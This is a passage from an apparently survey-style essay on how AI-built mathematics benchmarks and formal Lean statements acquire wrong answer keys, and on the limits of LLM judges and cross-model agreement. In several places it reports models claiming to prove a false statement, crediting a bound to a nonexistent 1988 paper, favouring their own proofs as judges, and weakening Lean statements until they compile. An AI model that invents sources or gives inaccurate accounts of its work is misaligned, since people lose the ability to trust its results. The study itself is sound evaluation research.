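Dropping the items that every model solves makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of wrong answer keys. If 20 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong key and all five models solve 400 of the others, the filter removes those 400 but keeps the 20, since a model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong keys rises from 2% to 3.3%. Most of the 20 will land in the hard group. If that group is half of what remains, as it roughly is in EternalMath, about one hard item in fifteen has a wrong key.

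Dekoninck and colleagues collected contest problems that the best models at the time had failed. Late in the work they still had 24 problems, but they kept only 12 after more careful checking.

One experiment by Ma and colleagues is hard to interpret for the same reason. They gave models the exact theorem behind each item, along with definitions and excerpts from the paper, and scores barely improved. They conclude that the items are difficult because they require long chains of reasoning. In the published example, however, a model that has the theorem only needs to substitute 181. Other items may require more than this one, or some answer keys may not follow from their theorems. The second explanation is less likely because 98 of 100 sampled items passed the team's expert audit.

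### From the abstract to the full text

Dekoninck and colleagues originally built ArXivMath from abstracts. An abstract usually states the paper's central result, and a question based on a few sentences has a better chance of making sense on its own. Each month Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the previous month's abstracts, skipped those without a single checkable answer, and wrote about 200 questions. The same model then ran a series of checks:

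- It discarded questions that a solver could not answer without the paper.
- It compared each question with the full paper and added conditions that the abstract had left out.
- It discarded questions whose answer a solver could reasonably infer from earlier work that the paper cites.
- It discarded papers whose authors reported using AI, even for writing text or code.
- It searched the web to confirm that the authors had published other work in the area.

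About 30 questions a month were left after these checks and a human review.

#### Missing context

The second check exists because abstracts leave out technical assumptions. Suppose an abstract states that the largest number of edges in a triangle-free graph with n points is 2n − 4, but the paper's second section says that all its graphs are planar, meaning they can be drawn without crossing lines. If the question omits "planar", the correct answer is n²/4 rounded down. For ten points, the key would be 16 but the correct answer would be 25, so a strong model would be marked wrong for answering correctly.

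If Gemini found the assumption, it could repair such a question instead of discarding it. Peyronnet and colleagues note that the assumption may be anywhere in the paper.

#### Guessable answers

The check on earlier work is meant to catch papers that confirm an expected result. If a paper proves a conjecture that a constant equals 3/7, a model can give the answer by repeating the conjecture, without working out the proof. Peyronnet and colleagues use a simpler test for their lemmas, dropping any that carry a reference because these only restate known results.

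A question can also have a shortcut that no earlier paper mentions. One ArXivMath question comes from a paper on shapes made of n unit squares joined along their edges. The paper gives precise bounds on the largest number of holes such a shape can have when no hole touches another hole or the outer boundary. Answering the question requires only the limit of that number divided by n as n grows, which is 1/3.

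That is much easier. Every hole uses at least four corner points of the grid, and no two holes can share one. A large region has about as many corner points as squares, so it can have at most one hole per four squares, which leaves three filled squares for each hole. Placing a hole at every second square of every second row achieves this ratio. The models answered correctly on every attempt, mostly using much cruder bounds than the paper's.

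Another question concerns networks of one-way links in which no point has more than four links, and asks what fraction of the points may have to be deleted to break every loop. Five points that are all linked to each other suggest 2/5, and about 90% of the models' attempts gave that answer, but the correct answer is 3/7, which comes from a particular network of seven points. None of the correct responses contained a valid proof that 3/7 is always enough, so the models that found the network got full credit for only half of the theorem.

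#### The August 2026 version

As models improved, Dekoninck and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the full text of the papers. It now has four stages.

The model first reads only the title and abstract and decides whether to examine the paper further, which eliminates about 95% of papers. It must accept any paper that disproves a conjecture, decides between competing conjectures, answers an open question in the negative or contradicts a prediction. For other papers, the abstract has to indicate that the answer itself was unknown. A difficult proof of an already conjectured formula does not qualify, because the solver is asked only for the formula. Much of the filtering for guessable answers therefore happens before the more compute-intensive reading.

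Next, the model reads the complete LaTeX source and writes one question or none. The question must define every unusual object and convention, and the answer must be a number or a formula with no words. The model also copies one to four passages that support the result.

In the third stage, the model receives the question and those passages with some surrounding text, but not the answer key. It works out the answer and goes through nine checks, such as whether an omitted assumption could change the answer. An item that fails any check is rejected. The fourth stage is human review.

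Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 came from papers that settled a problem which someone had previously stated as open.

Withholding the answer key makes the third stage a better test than asking a model whether it agrees with a given answer. But the verifying model is given only the passages that the generating model chose, so if the generator missed a convention stated twenty pages earlier, the verifier probably won't see it either. The verifier also doesn't have to prove anything, because the quoted theorem usually contains the answer. Agreement therefore mostly means that both models interpreted the same sentence in the same way. Dekoninck and colleagues give the verifier the whole paper for BrokenArXiv, their set of false statements.

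### Which errors does each design invite?

| | RealMath | EternalMath | ArXivMath, original | ArXivMath, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the question | One theorem | A result in the paper | The abstract, with conditions added from the paper | The full text |
| Form of the item | Fixed question | Template | Fixed question | Fixed question |
| Source of the key | The theorem | A script based on the theorem | The abstract | The full text |
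| What the solver sees | The question and the paper up to the theorem | The question | The question | The question |
| Yield | 280 questions from 4,000 papers | 891 templates from about 400 papers | About 30 questions a month | 57 questions in August |

The yields are not directly comparable because RealMath went through every paper in a period, while EternalMath started from papers selected as likely to contain something computable.

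A model that writes problems from an abstract or a single theorem will miss conditions stated elsewhere in the paper. The full text contains those conditions, but also many minor results, so the model has to pick one that matters. This is less of a problem with an abstract, which almost always states a central result. Under the August instructions, the model should prefer a main result and accept a secondary one only if it is substantial.

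A misread theorem spoils every item made from its template, just as a faulty seed does in ASyMOB. A template can also generate items that the theorem doesn't cover. If a result holds only for odd primes and the template allows every prime, the item with n = 2 may have a wrong answer key even if the others are correct. But a template can be tested on small cases, as with the two triangles above, and it can supply new numbers after the old ones have leaked, though this helps less against a model that has learned the formula.

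Computing the answer with a script protects against slips in long calculations, which matters when the answer has hundreds of digits. An answer quoted from the paper involves no calculation, and a reviewer can check it against the paper in a minute. Neither method reveals a misreading of the theorem. To find one, someone has to solve the problem from its wording alone or compute the answer by a different route.

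The source paper may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume that the theorems they collect are correct. They acknowledge that arXiv papers may not have been peer reviewed, but expect the resulting noise to be small. They also welcome some ambiguity in the statements as typical of real mathematics. That is reasonable for mathematics, but an answer key should be unambiguous. Ma and colleagues prefer leading journals and vetted preprints. ArXivMath originally checked the authors' record for a similar reason, although this also excludes good papers by newcomers, and the instructions published for the August version don't include the check.

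A published result can be wrong even after long acceptance. In September 2026, a paper by Gábor Nagy and Yue Zhou gave a counterexample to a well-known "theorem" from 1996. Dekoninck and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol twice to prove a true statement from the new paper and twice to prove its false opposite. The model rejected the true statement and claimed to prove the false one each time, citing the 1996 result in all four responses. A pipeline that had extracted a problem from the 1996 paper would have recorded the false result as the answer key, and a reviewer who compared the problem with the paper would have approved it.

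## How are proof problems and formal statements produced, and where do they go wrong?

RealMath's pipeline found an exact answer in fewer than 3% of the theorems it processed. Using the rest means asking for proofs, either in ordinary language, which usually requires a judge, or in Lean, which requires translating the theorem first. In both cases the statement has to be true and complete as printed.

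### Lemmas from new papers

Peyronnet and colleagues use lemmas for LemmaBench because a lemma is usually a smaller step than a theorem, and models have a better chance of proving it. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A script finds the lemmas in a paper's LaTeX source.
2. A language model retrieves the definitions and assumptions on which each lemma depends.
3. A judge reads the lemma with this material and decides whether it is self-contained.
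4. The model under test writes a proof in numbered steps, and a judge accepts or rejects it.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. One of their examples, from a paper on optimisation, can be understood and proved without the rest of that paper. If au ≤ b + c log u, where a and c are positive and u is at least 1, then u is at most the larger of e^(b/c) and 4c²/a². For the proof, if u is larger than e^(b/c), then b is smaller than c log u, so au < 2c log u. Since log u is smaller than √u, this gives √u < 2c/a, and squaring both sides gives u < 4c²/a².

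If the paper had declared c positive on its second page and the lemma had not repeated this condition, the item would be false, though its wording would look normal. For example, when a = 1, b = 10, c = −1 and u = 7, the assumption holds because 7 is less than 10 − log 7, which is about 8.05, but u exceeds the lemma's bound of 4.

Peyronnet and colleagues tried two ways of retrieving such assumptions. In the first, the model reads everything in the paper before the lemma. In the second, a model lists the unfamiliar objects in the lemma, a search collects the paragraphs that mention or seem to define them, and another model call extracts the definitions. The second method uses a fifth to a tenth as many tokens, but it finds less. A search for the symbol c, for example, could easily miss the sentence "all constants are positive".

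They tested both methods on 376 lemmas from one week of August 2025, and mathematicians checked a large share of the lemmas that the judge had passed:

| Model that retrieved the definitions | Judge | Passed, full text | Of these, confirmed by people | Passed, search | Of these, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 96.5% | 36.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 78.5% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 85.0% |
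| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 64.4% | 88.2% | 25.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | o3 | 47.6% | 78.1% | 19.4% | 75.5% |

In the worst case, one in four lemmas that passed was still missing something. Surprisingly, the last two rows show that OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than GPT-4, passed fewer of the same lemmas, but people confirmed a smaller share of those it passed, so a judge can be strict about the wrong things.

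#### Two judges with different standards

Peyronnet and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether each other's lemmas were self-contained. Gemini had retrieved the definitions for 254 lemmas and passed them all. GPT-5 accepted 183 of these and rejected 71. Human reviewers confirmed all 183, but found that 17 of the 71 rejected lemmas were also self-contained. Gemini accepted 293 of the 296 lemmas that GPT-5 had passed. Peyronnet and colleagues concluded that the two models apply substantially different standards, and chose GPT-5 as the main model for the benchmark because it judged more reliably.

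These numbers do not match the table. If 183 + 17 = 200 of the 254 lemmas were self-contained, the share is 79%, but the table gives 96.5% for what seems to be the same set (67.4% of 376 is about 253). The reviewers may have differed on which notions count as common knowledge, or the table may rest on a smaller sample. The true share for this batch could be anywhere between the two figures. Gemini's approval of GPT-5's lemmas was also weak evidence that they were self-contained. By the table's figures, about 30 of the 296 were not, and Gemini objected to only three.

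None of these checks test whether a lemma is true. If the paper's lemma is false, it can pass as self-contained.

#### Judging the proofs

In the first edition, in September 2025, about 240 lemmas remained, and the judges accepted proofs for between 7% and 12.3% of them, depending on the model. Expert mathematicians then read 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed 83% of GPT-5's, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Each of these three models had judged its own proofs. The experts read only 10 to 20 proofs per model, so a single verdict moves these rates by 5 to 10 points. They read no rejected proofs, so it is unknown how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

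Peyronnet and colleagues take these results as evidence that the judges are reliable, on the grounds that checking a proof is easier than finding one. But if between a sixth and a third of the accepted proofs are wrong, scores are noticeably too high. They had no human figures for the two 2026 editions, and expected the newer judges to do at least as well. That may be true of a good judge, but the judges differ a great deal. This is the share of proofs that each accepted in the April 2026 edition, which had 120 lemmas:

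| Proofs written by | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 51.7% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 40.9% | 51.8% |

GPT-5.5's score changes by 25 points depending on the judge. The choice of judge also affects which model comes first, because Gemini 3.1 ranks its own proofs above GPT-5.5's. As a sensible precaution, Peyronnet and colleagues report the strictest judge's figure as the main result, but that judge is also the model that comes first.

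In February 2026 they also tried a stricter method, in which the judge grades every step and a single bad step fails the whole proof. GPT-5's score fell from 29.6% to 15%. They consider the method too strict because the judge rejected proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore.

### Theorems from computer science papers

Theoretical computer science papers consist largely of theorems with long proofs, and two recent benchmarks draw on them. Unlike LemmaBench, both map how a paper's results depend on each other before writing any items.

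*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built from papers at the main theoretical computer science conferences between 2020 and 2026. A program lists every theorem, lemma and definition in a paper, and a language model works out which results each proof uses. In one example, theorem T states that an algorithm finishes in a reasonable time. Its proof uses lemma C, that a sequence stays bounded, which is proved from lemmas A and B. Ranks follow these dependencies, with definitions at 0, A and B at 1, C at 2 and T at 3. An item for T contains the paper's text up to the proof, without any other results of rank 3 or above, so that a corollary of T cannot give the answer away.

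The pipeline can use this map to adjust the difficulty. A solver who receives A, B and C only has to combine them. If the pipeline hides C, the solver has to discover and prove it. By hiding different numbers of results, the pipeline can turn one theorem into several items, the hardest of which requires most of the paper's argument.

The program rejects a paper if its map contains a loop, since a result cannot depend on itself. This check usually won't find a missing link, because a missing link usually creates no loop. If the model fails to record that T needs C, and C appears later in the paper, the solver is not given C and the item is harder than intended.

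The riskiest step is probably compression. To keep each item under 10,000 tokens, a model deletes sections that seem irrelevant and shortens the rest. It can easily mistake a sentence that sets a paper-wide convention for padding. Other models, not people, then decide which tasks stay in the benchmark by checking that each item defines all its objects and that the paper's own proof still works.

Paparas and colleagues give their judge the paper's proof for comparison, which LemmaBench does not do. To test the judge, experts labelled 100 model-written proofs from tasks outside the benchmark, half correct and half incorrect, and the judge agreed with more than 90% of the labels. Paparas and colleagues call this set held out, but they also describe using expert labels to tune the judge's instructions automatically. If they tuned and tested the judge on the same labels, the 90% figure is optimistic.

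#### Keeping the rules of the game

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 398 theorems from 138 papers at two 2026 conferences. It takes one to four main theorems from each paper and withholds all of the paper's own lemmas. The solver may consult an offline library of the earlier work that the paper cites.

Their main contribution is a set of expert-written rules for details that ordinary extraction misses. Many theorems in this field hold only under a computational model, which specifies what an algorithm may do. For example, any algorithm that sorts n numbers only by comparing two at a time needs about n log n steps in the worst case. Without that restriction the claim is false, because an algorithm can sort whole numbers between 1 and n in about n steps by counting how often each occurs. The order of events also matters. In a forecasting problem, a guarantee may depend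 on whether the forecaster commits to a prediction before or after seeing some piece of information. The rules restore such conditions when the theorem's wording leaves them out.

Another rule prevents problem statements from giving away the solution. A paper may state that "Algorithm 1" achieves some running time. Including Algorithm 1 would give away most of the solution, and omitting it would leave the statement meaningless. The pipeline therefore rewrites the theorem to claim that some algorithm achieves this running time under the same assumptions. The new claim is slightly weaker, since any algorithm will do, but this is fair because the solver's task is to find one.

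Yang and colleagues developed the rules on 21 statements. They then read these and 40 others by hand, and judged all 40 of the new ones to be faithful to the papers and self-contained. That is a better result than LemmaBench's, but nobody reviewed the other 337 statements this way, and a few per cent of them could still be faulty even though the 40 were not. One of the team also read ten proofs that the judge had accepted, and all ten were correct.

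### Problems from exams and textbooks

Extraction is simpler when the source is a list of exercises, because their author has already tried to make each one complete. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws its problems from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a Chinese student contest and textbooks. It excludes formats such as true-or-false questions and keeps problems that need a full argument.

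The team then used models to find the hard problems. Several leading models wrote proofs of each problem, and an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged every proof several times. If it consistently accepted all the proofs of a problem, the team dropped the problem as too easy. If its verdicts on a proof differed, the team kept the proof, because such a proof is likely to contain a subtle error or a subtle correct step.

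A badly worded problem can also make a judge's verdicts inconsistent, so this filter may collect bad items, like EternalMath's difficulty filter. Here, however, experts with doctoral-level training read everything that was left. They checked each problem's wording, verified or corrected its reference solution, and threw out malformed proofs. This left 245 problems and 888 model-written proofs, each proof with an expert verdict that separates fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix.

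When judging the 888 proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid ones but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. At these error rates, a model that proves 30% of the problems correctly would score about 72% with Opus 4.8 as the judge and about 42% with GPT-5.5. The team selected proofs that are hard to judge, so ordinary proofs should cause fewer mistakes, but a strong model's wrong proofs often look like the ones in this set.

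Kong and colleagues therefore trained their own judge on about 2,000 expert verdicts, and they accept a proof only if the judge accepts it in all eight separate passes. The judge did better than GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. Most of its training data is proofs of the benchmark's own problems, which suits a fixed set, but it is less clear how well such a judge would work on a benchmark that changes every week.

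*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the 253 exercises in *Randomized Algorithms*, a standard graduate textbook by Rajeev Motwani and Prabhakar Raghavan. People took screenshots of the exercises and added any lemma that an exercise refers to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted the images to LaTeX, and a researcher checked every statement against the book. Four models then wrote proofs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each one 1 or 0.

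Finally, people reviewed a random 20% of the verdicts. The team would accept all of the automatic verdicts if the reviewers disagreed with no more than 20% of the sample, and would otherwise run the evaluation again. This tolerance is too loose for the team's comparison of the models. Claude proved 168 exercises and Gemini 3 Pro proved 157. Since the rule allows around 50 wrong verdicts per model and Claude was marking its own proofs, the top two places could easily be the other way round.

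The five benchmarks use people in very different places:

| Benchmark | Items | What people read | What it takes to accept a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LemmaBench, first edition | About 240 | Many of the statements and 44 accepted proofs | One verdict |
| TCS-Bench | 300 | 100 proofs from other tasks | Three of four verdicts, with the paper's proof at hand |
| TCSAlgBench | 398 | 61 statements and 10 accepted proofs | Two of three verdicts |
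| AdvancedMathBench | 245 | Every problem and 888 proofs | Eight of eight verdicts from a specially trained judge |
| *Randomized Algorithms* | 253 | Every statement and 20% of the verdicts | One verdict |

### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Formal statements remove the need for a judge of proofs, but Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step, also accepts valid proofs of mistranslated theorems.

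A problem in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 Lean statements, shows how a small change can alter a theorem's meaning. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that M is a proper subset of N. This is true because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, so b = a + 2 gives a² + 1, and b = 2 gives 1, which is not in M.

The Lean version uses natural numbers, which have no negatives. Lean still has to give 1 − 4 some value, and by convention that value is 0. The subtraction therefore stops at zero, and N changes:

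| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same expression in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M still contains 2, from a = 1, but N no longer does, and the inclusion now runs the other way. This makes the formal statement false, so no model can prove it. Doing the subtraction in the integers would fix the problem.

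This example comes from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which audits five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The audit uses programs written to look for risky patterns. One program finds subtractions of natural numbers, tries to prove that the result cannot go below zero, and reports the statement if the proof fails. Others look for division by zero, which Lean also sets to 0, concrete counterexamples, and assumptions that contradict each other.

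The audit produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings that a person would have to investigate. For 398 findings, the software produced a certificate, such as a counterexample, that Lean can check. Neither number is an error rate. The audit covered 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, seven of them versions of miniF2F, so the same defect can count several times. Half of the certified defects, 199, are unproved assumptions in ProverBench's files that a solver could cite instead of proving anything. FormalMath's full set has 141 certified defects, or about one for every 40 problems. This is closer to a usable error rate, but it is a minimum because the programs cannot check whether a statement means the same as the English.

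#### Defects that make a problem easier

A false statement lowers every model's score, but other mistranslations raise scores by making the theorem easier to prove. An early CombiBench problem concerned an infinite repeating word and the length N of its shortest repeating block. To express "shortest", the translator required that the word not repeat after any number of letters smaller than N. That included zero, and every word is unchanged by a shift of zero letters, so no word meets the condition. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem without solving the original problem.

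Omitting part of a problem from its formal statement has a milder effect. A 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and for the cases where equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) reports mismatches between the formal and English statements for about half of miniF2F's problems. It also notes that researchers were still finding errors and unprovable theorems in miniF2F in April 2025, four years after its release.

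A perfect translation carries over any errors in the source. ProverBench includes the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and gives a formula for its solutions in terms of x and u = y − 2x, but the formula swaps x and u. The solution x = 1, y = 4 gives u = 2, and the formula then requires 1 + 2√3 to be a power of 2 + √3, which it is not.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how such defects affect scores. They corrected 20 statements with certified defects and gave both versions to two small theorem provers. Neither proved any of the originals. One proved three of the corrected statements, and the other proved two. The sample is tiny and the provers are weak by current standards, but the corrections clearly raised scores. On ProofNet, the provers' scores fell after people repaired statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that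 the statements are sound.

They also asked language models to look for differences in meaning, using 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were justified. The alarms can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still has to rule out about three false alarms for each real error.

Even when the statement is correct, the score can be wrong, because a carelessly built scoring program may accept an output that the kernel never fully checked.

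### Translations that compile

Most large formal benchmarks now begin with a language model that translates English into Lean. The obvious automatic check is whether the result compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how much this check misses. It had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis, leaving the proofs blank.

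The best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could ask a specialised model for a first draft, search Lean's mathematical library, and run its attempts through Lean to read the error messages. It produced a statement that compiled for 87.2% of the 227. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each graded, from 0 to 10, how closely the Lean statement matched the English in meaning. The team counted a translation as faithful only if both grades were at least 9, and 57.7% passed.

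The judges had thus rejected 67 translations that compiled. Three human reviewers read all 67 blind. The majority agreed with the judges on 54 and considered the other 13 faithful. The 54 confirmed errors account for 23.8 of the 29.5 points between the two percentages. One expert also read 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found 67 of them faithful. If that rate holds for all the accepted translations, about 61% of the 227 statements had a faithful translation, close to the automatic figure.

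On 69 rejected translations, any two reviewers gave the same verdict only 70% to 75% of the time, not far above chance. One disputed case is the claim that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's library assigns them the zero matrix as an inverse by convention. The formal statement is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in Lean but does not contain the identity. Even an expert has to know this convention, or look it up, to notice the error. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

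In another case, the English condition requires a function to map every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version introduces a loop but never uses it, and requires only that some shrinkable loop exist. This condition is always true, because a loop that stays at one point is shrinkable.

#### Why error messages are a mixed blessing

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with each combination of its tools. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With only Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The error messages were by far the most useful tool, but they also raised the number of compiled translations that the judges rejected from 9 to 76. A model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles may remove the part that was hard to express.

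A model used to check formal translations can miss errors. Herald, a model specialised for translating mathematics into Lean, had a published accuracy of 97% on miniF2F. In that evaluation, one model translated each Lean statement back into English and another compared the result with the original. Yousefzadeh and Cao repeated this procedure and also got 97%, but when they checked the translations by hand, only 67% were correct.

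#### When the translator outgrows the judge

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. More than 94% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections, with access to Lean, and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge and some to defective textbook statements.

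This review missed about one error in six on cases that people had labelled, and Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own work. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, even though Lean proved the two equivalent.

A judge's rejections become less reliable as the translations improve, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of them and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of them and 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct. Discarding everything the judge rejects would then remove nine bad items and about a tenth of the good ones. This may still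 be worthwhile for a benchmark, since good items are easy to replace, but the rejection rate no longer indicates how good the translations are.

### Review by someone who knows Lean

Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that every formal benchmark include a formal proof of each statement. This would have exposed the FormalMath problem, because nobody can prove a false statement. It would be less effective against statements that are too weak, since these are easier to prove, although someone proving a theorem with contradictory hypotheses would probably notice that the proof is suspiciously short. Writing the proofs also takes considerable work, and one olympiad problem in miniF2F took about 1,200 lines of Lean. For recent research results, a formal proof may not exist yet, and producing one is the task set for the models.

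Yang and colleagues automatically screen the Lean statements that accompany their benchmark. Each one must compile, its translation back into English must match the original, and two models must agree that the statement is not trivial or empty. Statements for 221 of the 398 theorems passed. They call these statements provisional and offer them as a starting point for later work, which seems right given what happened with Herald.

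ArXivLean is the formal benchmark that Dekoninck and colleagues run on MathArena. They refresh it every three months instead of monthly because translation into Lean is expensive. For the September 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra selected new results with short statements from arXiv papers and translated them. One question from the June edition, for example, asks for a proof that there are infinitely many different arrangements of 840 equal balls that all touch a central ball in twelve-dimensional space. After checks on the paper's assumptions and on earlier work, a team member experienced in Lean does the final review, comparing each formal statement with the claim in the paper.

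The reviewer also removes any statement whose proof would be unreasonably hard to write in Lean. Without this step, models score close to zero, so the benchmark can't distinguish between them. The September edition has 53 questions, of which Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. Each model receives both the English problem and the Lean statement, and a program called Comparator checks that the model has proved the original statement and not an altered one.

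The reviewer's two tasks affect the score differently. Comparing the statements removes errors, while judging whether a proof is feasible changes what the benchmark covers, because results that depend on definitions missing from Lean's library, or on long chains of earlier theorems, are more likely to be excluded. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for short statements narrows the coverage, and they plan to relax the feasibility requirement as models improve.

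## What can automatic checks and agreement tests establish?

A few automatic checks settle a narrow point with certainty, as when Lean verifies a proof. Most others compare two verdicts and count a match as a good sign, but what a match shows depends on what is compared. If several models give the same answer to a question, that is evidence for the answer, and if they all contradict the recorded key, that is evidence against the key. Agreement between a judge and a person is evidence that the judge is reliable, but it is not evidence about the key.

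### Several models give the same answer

Suppose three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and spread their mistakes evenly over ten plausible wrong answers per question, so each model gives any particular wrong answer 2% of the time. If the models err independently, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all give the same wrong answer on 10 × 0.02³ = 0.008%. A unanimous answer is then wrong about once in 6,400 cases, a lower error rate than most human answer keys have.

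Now suppose one question in twenty contains a trap that leads all three models to the same wrong answer, while each model still gets 80% right overall.

| | Independent mistakes | A trap in 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| All three give the right answer | 51.2% | 56.7% |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 0.008% | 5.0% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.016% | 8.1% |

One in twelve unanimous answers is now wrong. The models also agree on 62% of questions, up from 51%, so someone who looked only at the agreement rate would think the answers had improved.

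Real models are closer to the right-hand column. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' responses to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first (71 models, four options per question), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the second (349 models, mostly ten options), the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. The accurate models that a benchmark builder would most like to consult are therefore the most likely to share a mistake.

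Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This raised the scores of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and lowered the scores of stronger models. Benchmarks whose answer keys come from a model have the same problem.

Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation), where k is the number of voters. For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Even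 an unlimited number of similarly correlated models could not provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right on 99.99%. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote on one dataset and better on the other two. The tasks were judgements about language, on which people also disagree, so the figures do not apply directly to mathematics.

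For two judges that screen out bad items, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a classical formula for the share of false claims that both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the first judge accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%, then 0.5% get past both judges when ρ = 0. With ρ = 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the outputs of 15 open models, 2.1% get past both. In the worst case, the first judge accepts every false claim that the second accepts, and 5% get past both. Out of 200 false items, these three cases would let through about one, four and ten.

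The usual way to reduce the correlation between judges is to choose them from different companies. In one set of comparisons, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. Each judge's accuracy mattered more than its family.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. They give each judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A judge that accepts both must have made a mistake. If two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true one, the check exposes 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, both judges accept only the false claim, so the check cannot distinguish their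 answers from correct ones.

Models can agree on a wrong answer to a mathematics question. In the ArXivMath question about deleting points from a network, 89.6% of attempts gave 2/5, though the correct answer is 3/7. Three attempts drawn at random would all have given 2/5 about 72% of the time, and a pipeline that took its answer key from such a vote would have recorded the wrong number. The models reached 2/5 in different ways. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often credited the bound to a 1988 result that does not exist, Gemini 3 Pro derived it from an unrelated conjecture, and two other models usually attempted a proof. Different arguments for the same answer can look like independent confirmation when they are all rationalisations of the same first guess.

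Asking models to think again seems to do little, but giving them new information helps more. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. Between 13% and 22% of these answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% on a harder one. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Adding retrieved documents that argued against the consensus overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

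### Models contradict the answer key

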